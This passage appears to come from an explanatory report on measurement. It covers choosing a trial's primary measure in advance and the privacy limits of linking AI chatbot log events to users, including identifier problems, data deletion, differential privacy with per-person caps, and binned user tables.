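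Researchers should also name their primary measure in advance, based on the decision the trial is meant to inform. If they can choose the better of two results afterwards, the risk of a false positive may be almost 10% instead of 5%. If both measures are equally important, researchers can use a stricter significance threshold for each.

### Privacy limits in AI logs

Figures that require linking events to people are the hardest for AI companies to produce, because user identifiers are imperfect. Some people use a chatbot without an account, some have several accounts and some share one. If identifiers change every week, someone who gets bad replies in ten different weeks is counted as ten people.

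Linking also creates a privacy risk. A record of everyone whose messages suggested suicidal thoughts would be dangerous if it leaked, and people might stop seeking help if they knew the record existed. A company can reduce the risk by storing only a random identifier and a running count for each user, and deleting both when the observation window ends. But a company that deletes its counts every month cannot publish a yearly share.

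Published totals can also reveal something about individuals if the numbers are small. One protection is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a total that it reveals almost nothing about whether any particular person is in the data. The noise has to hide even the person with the most events. One person can add at most one to the count of affected users but could add hundreds to the count of events, so the company must first cap the events it counts per person. With a cap of 20, the count of events needs 20 times as much noise as the count of users.

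A table of how many users had one event, two to four, or five or more avoids most of this problem. Each user appears in only one row, so the table needs little more noise than a single count of users, and it shows whether the events are spread widely or concentrated among a few users.
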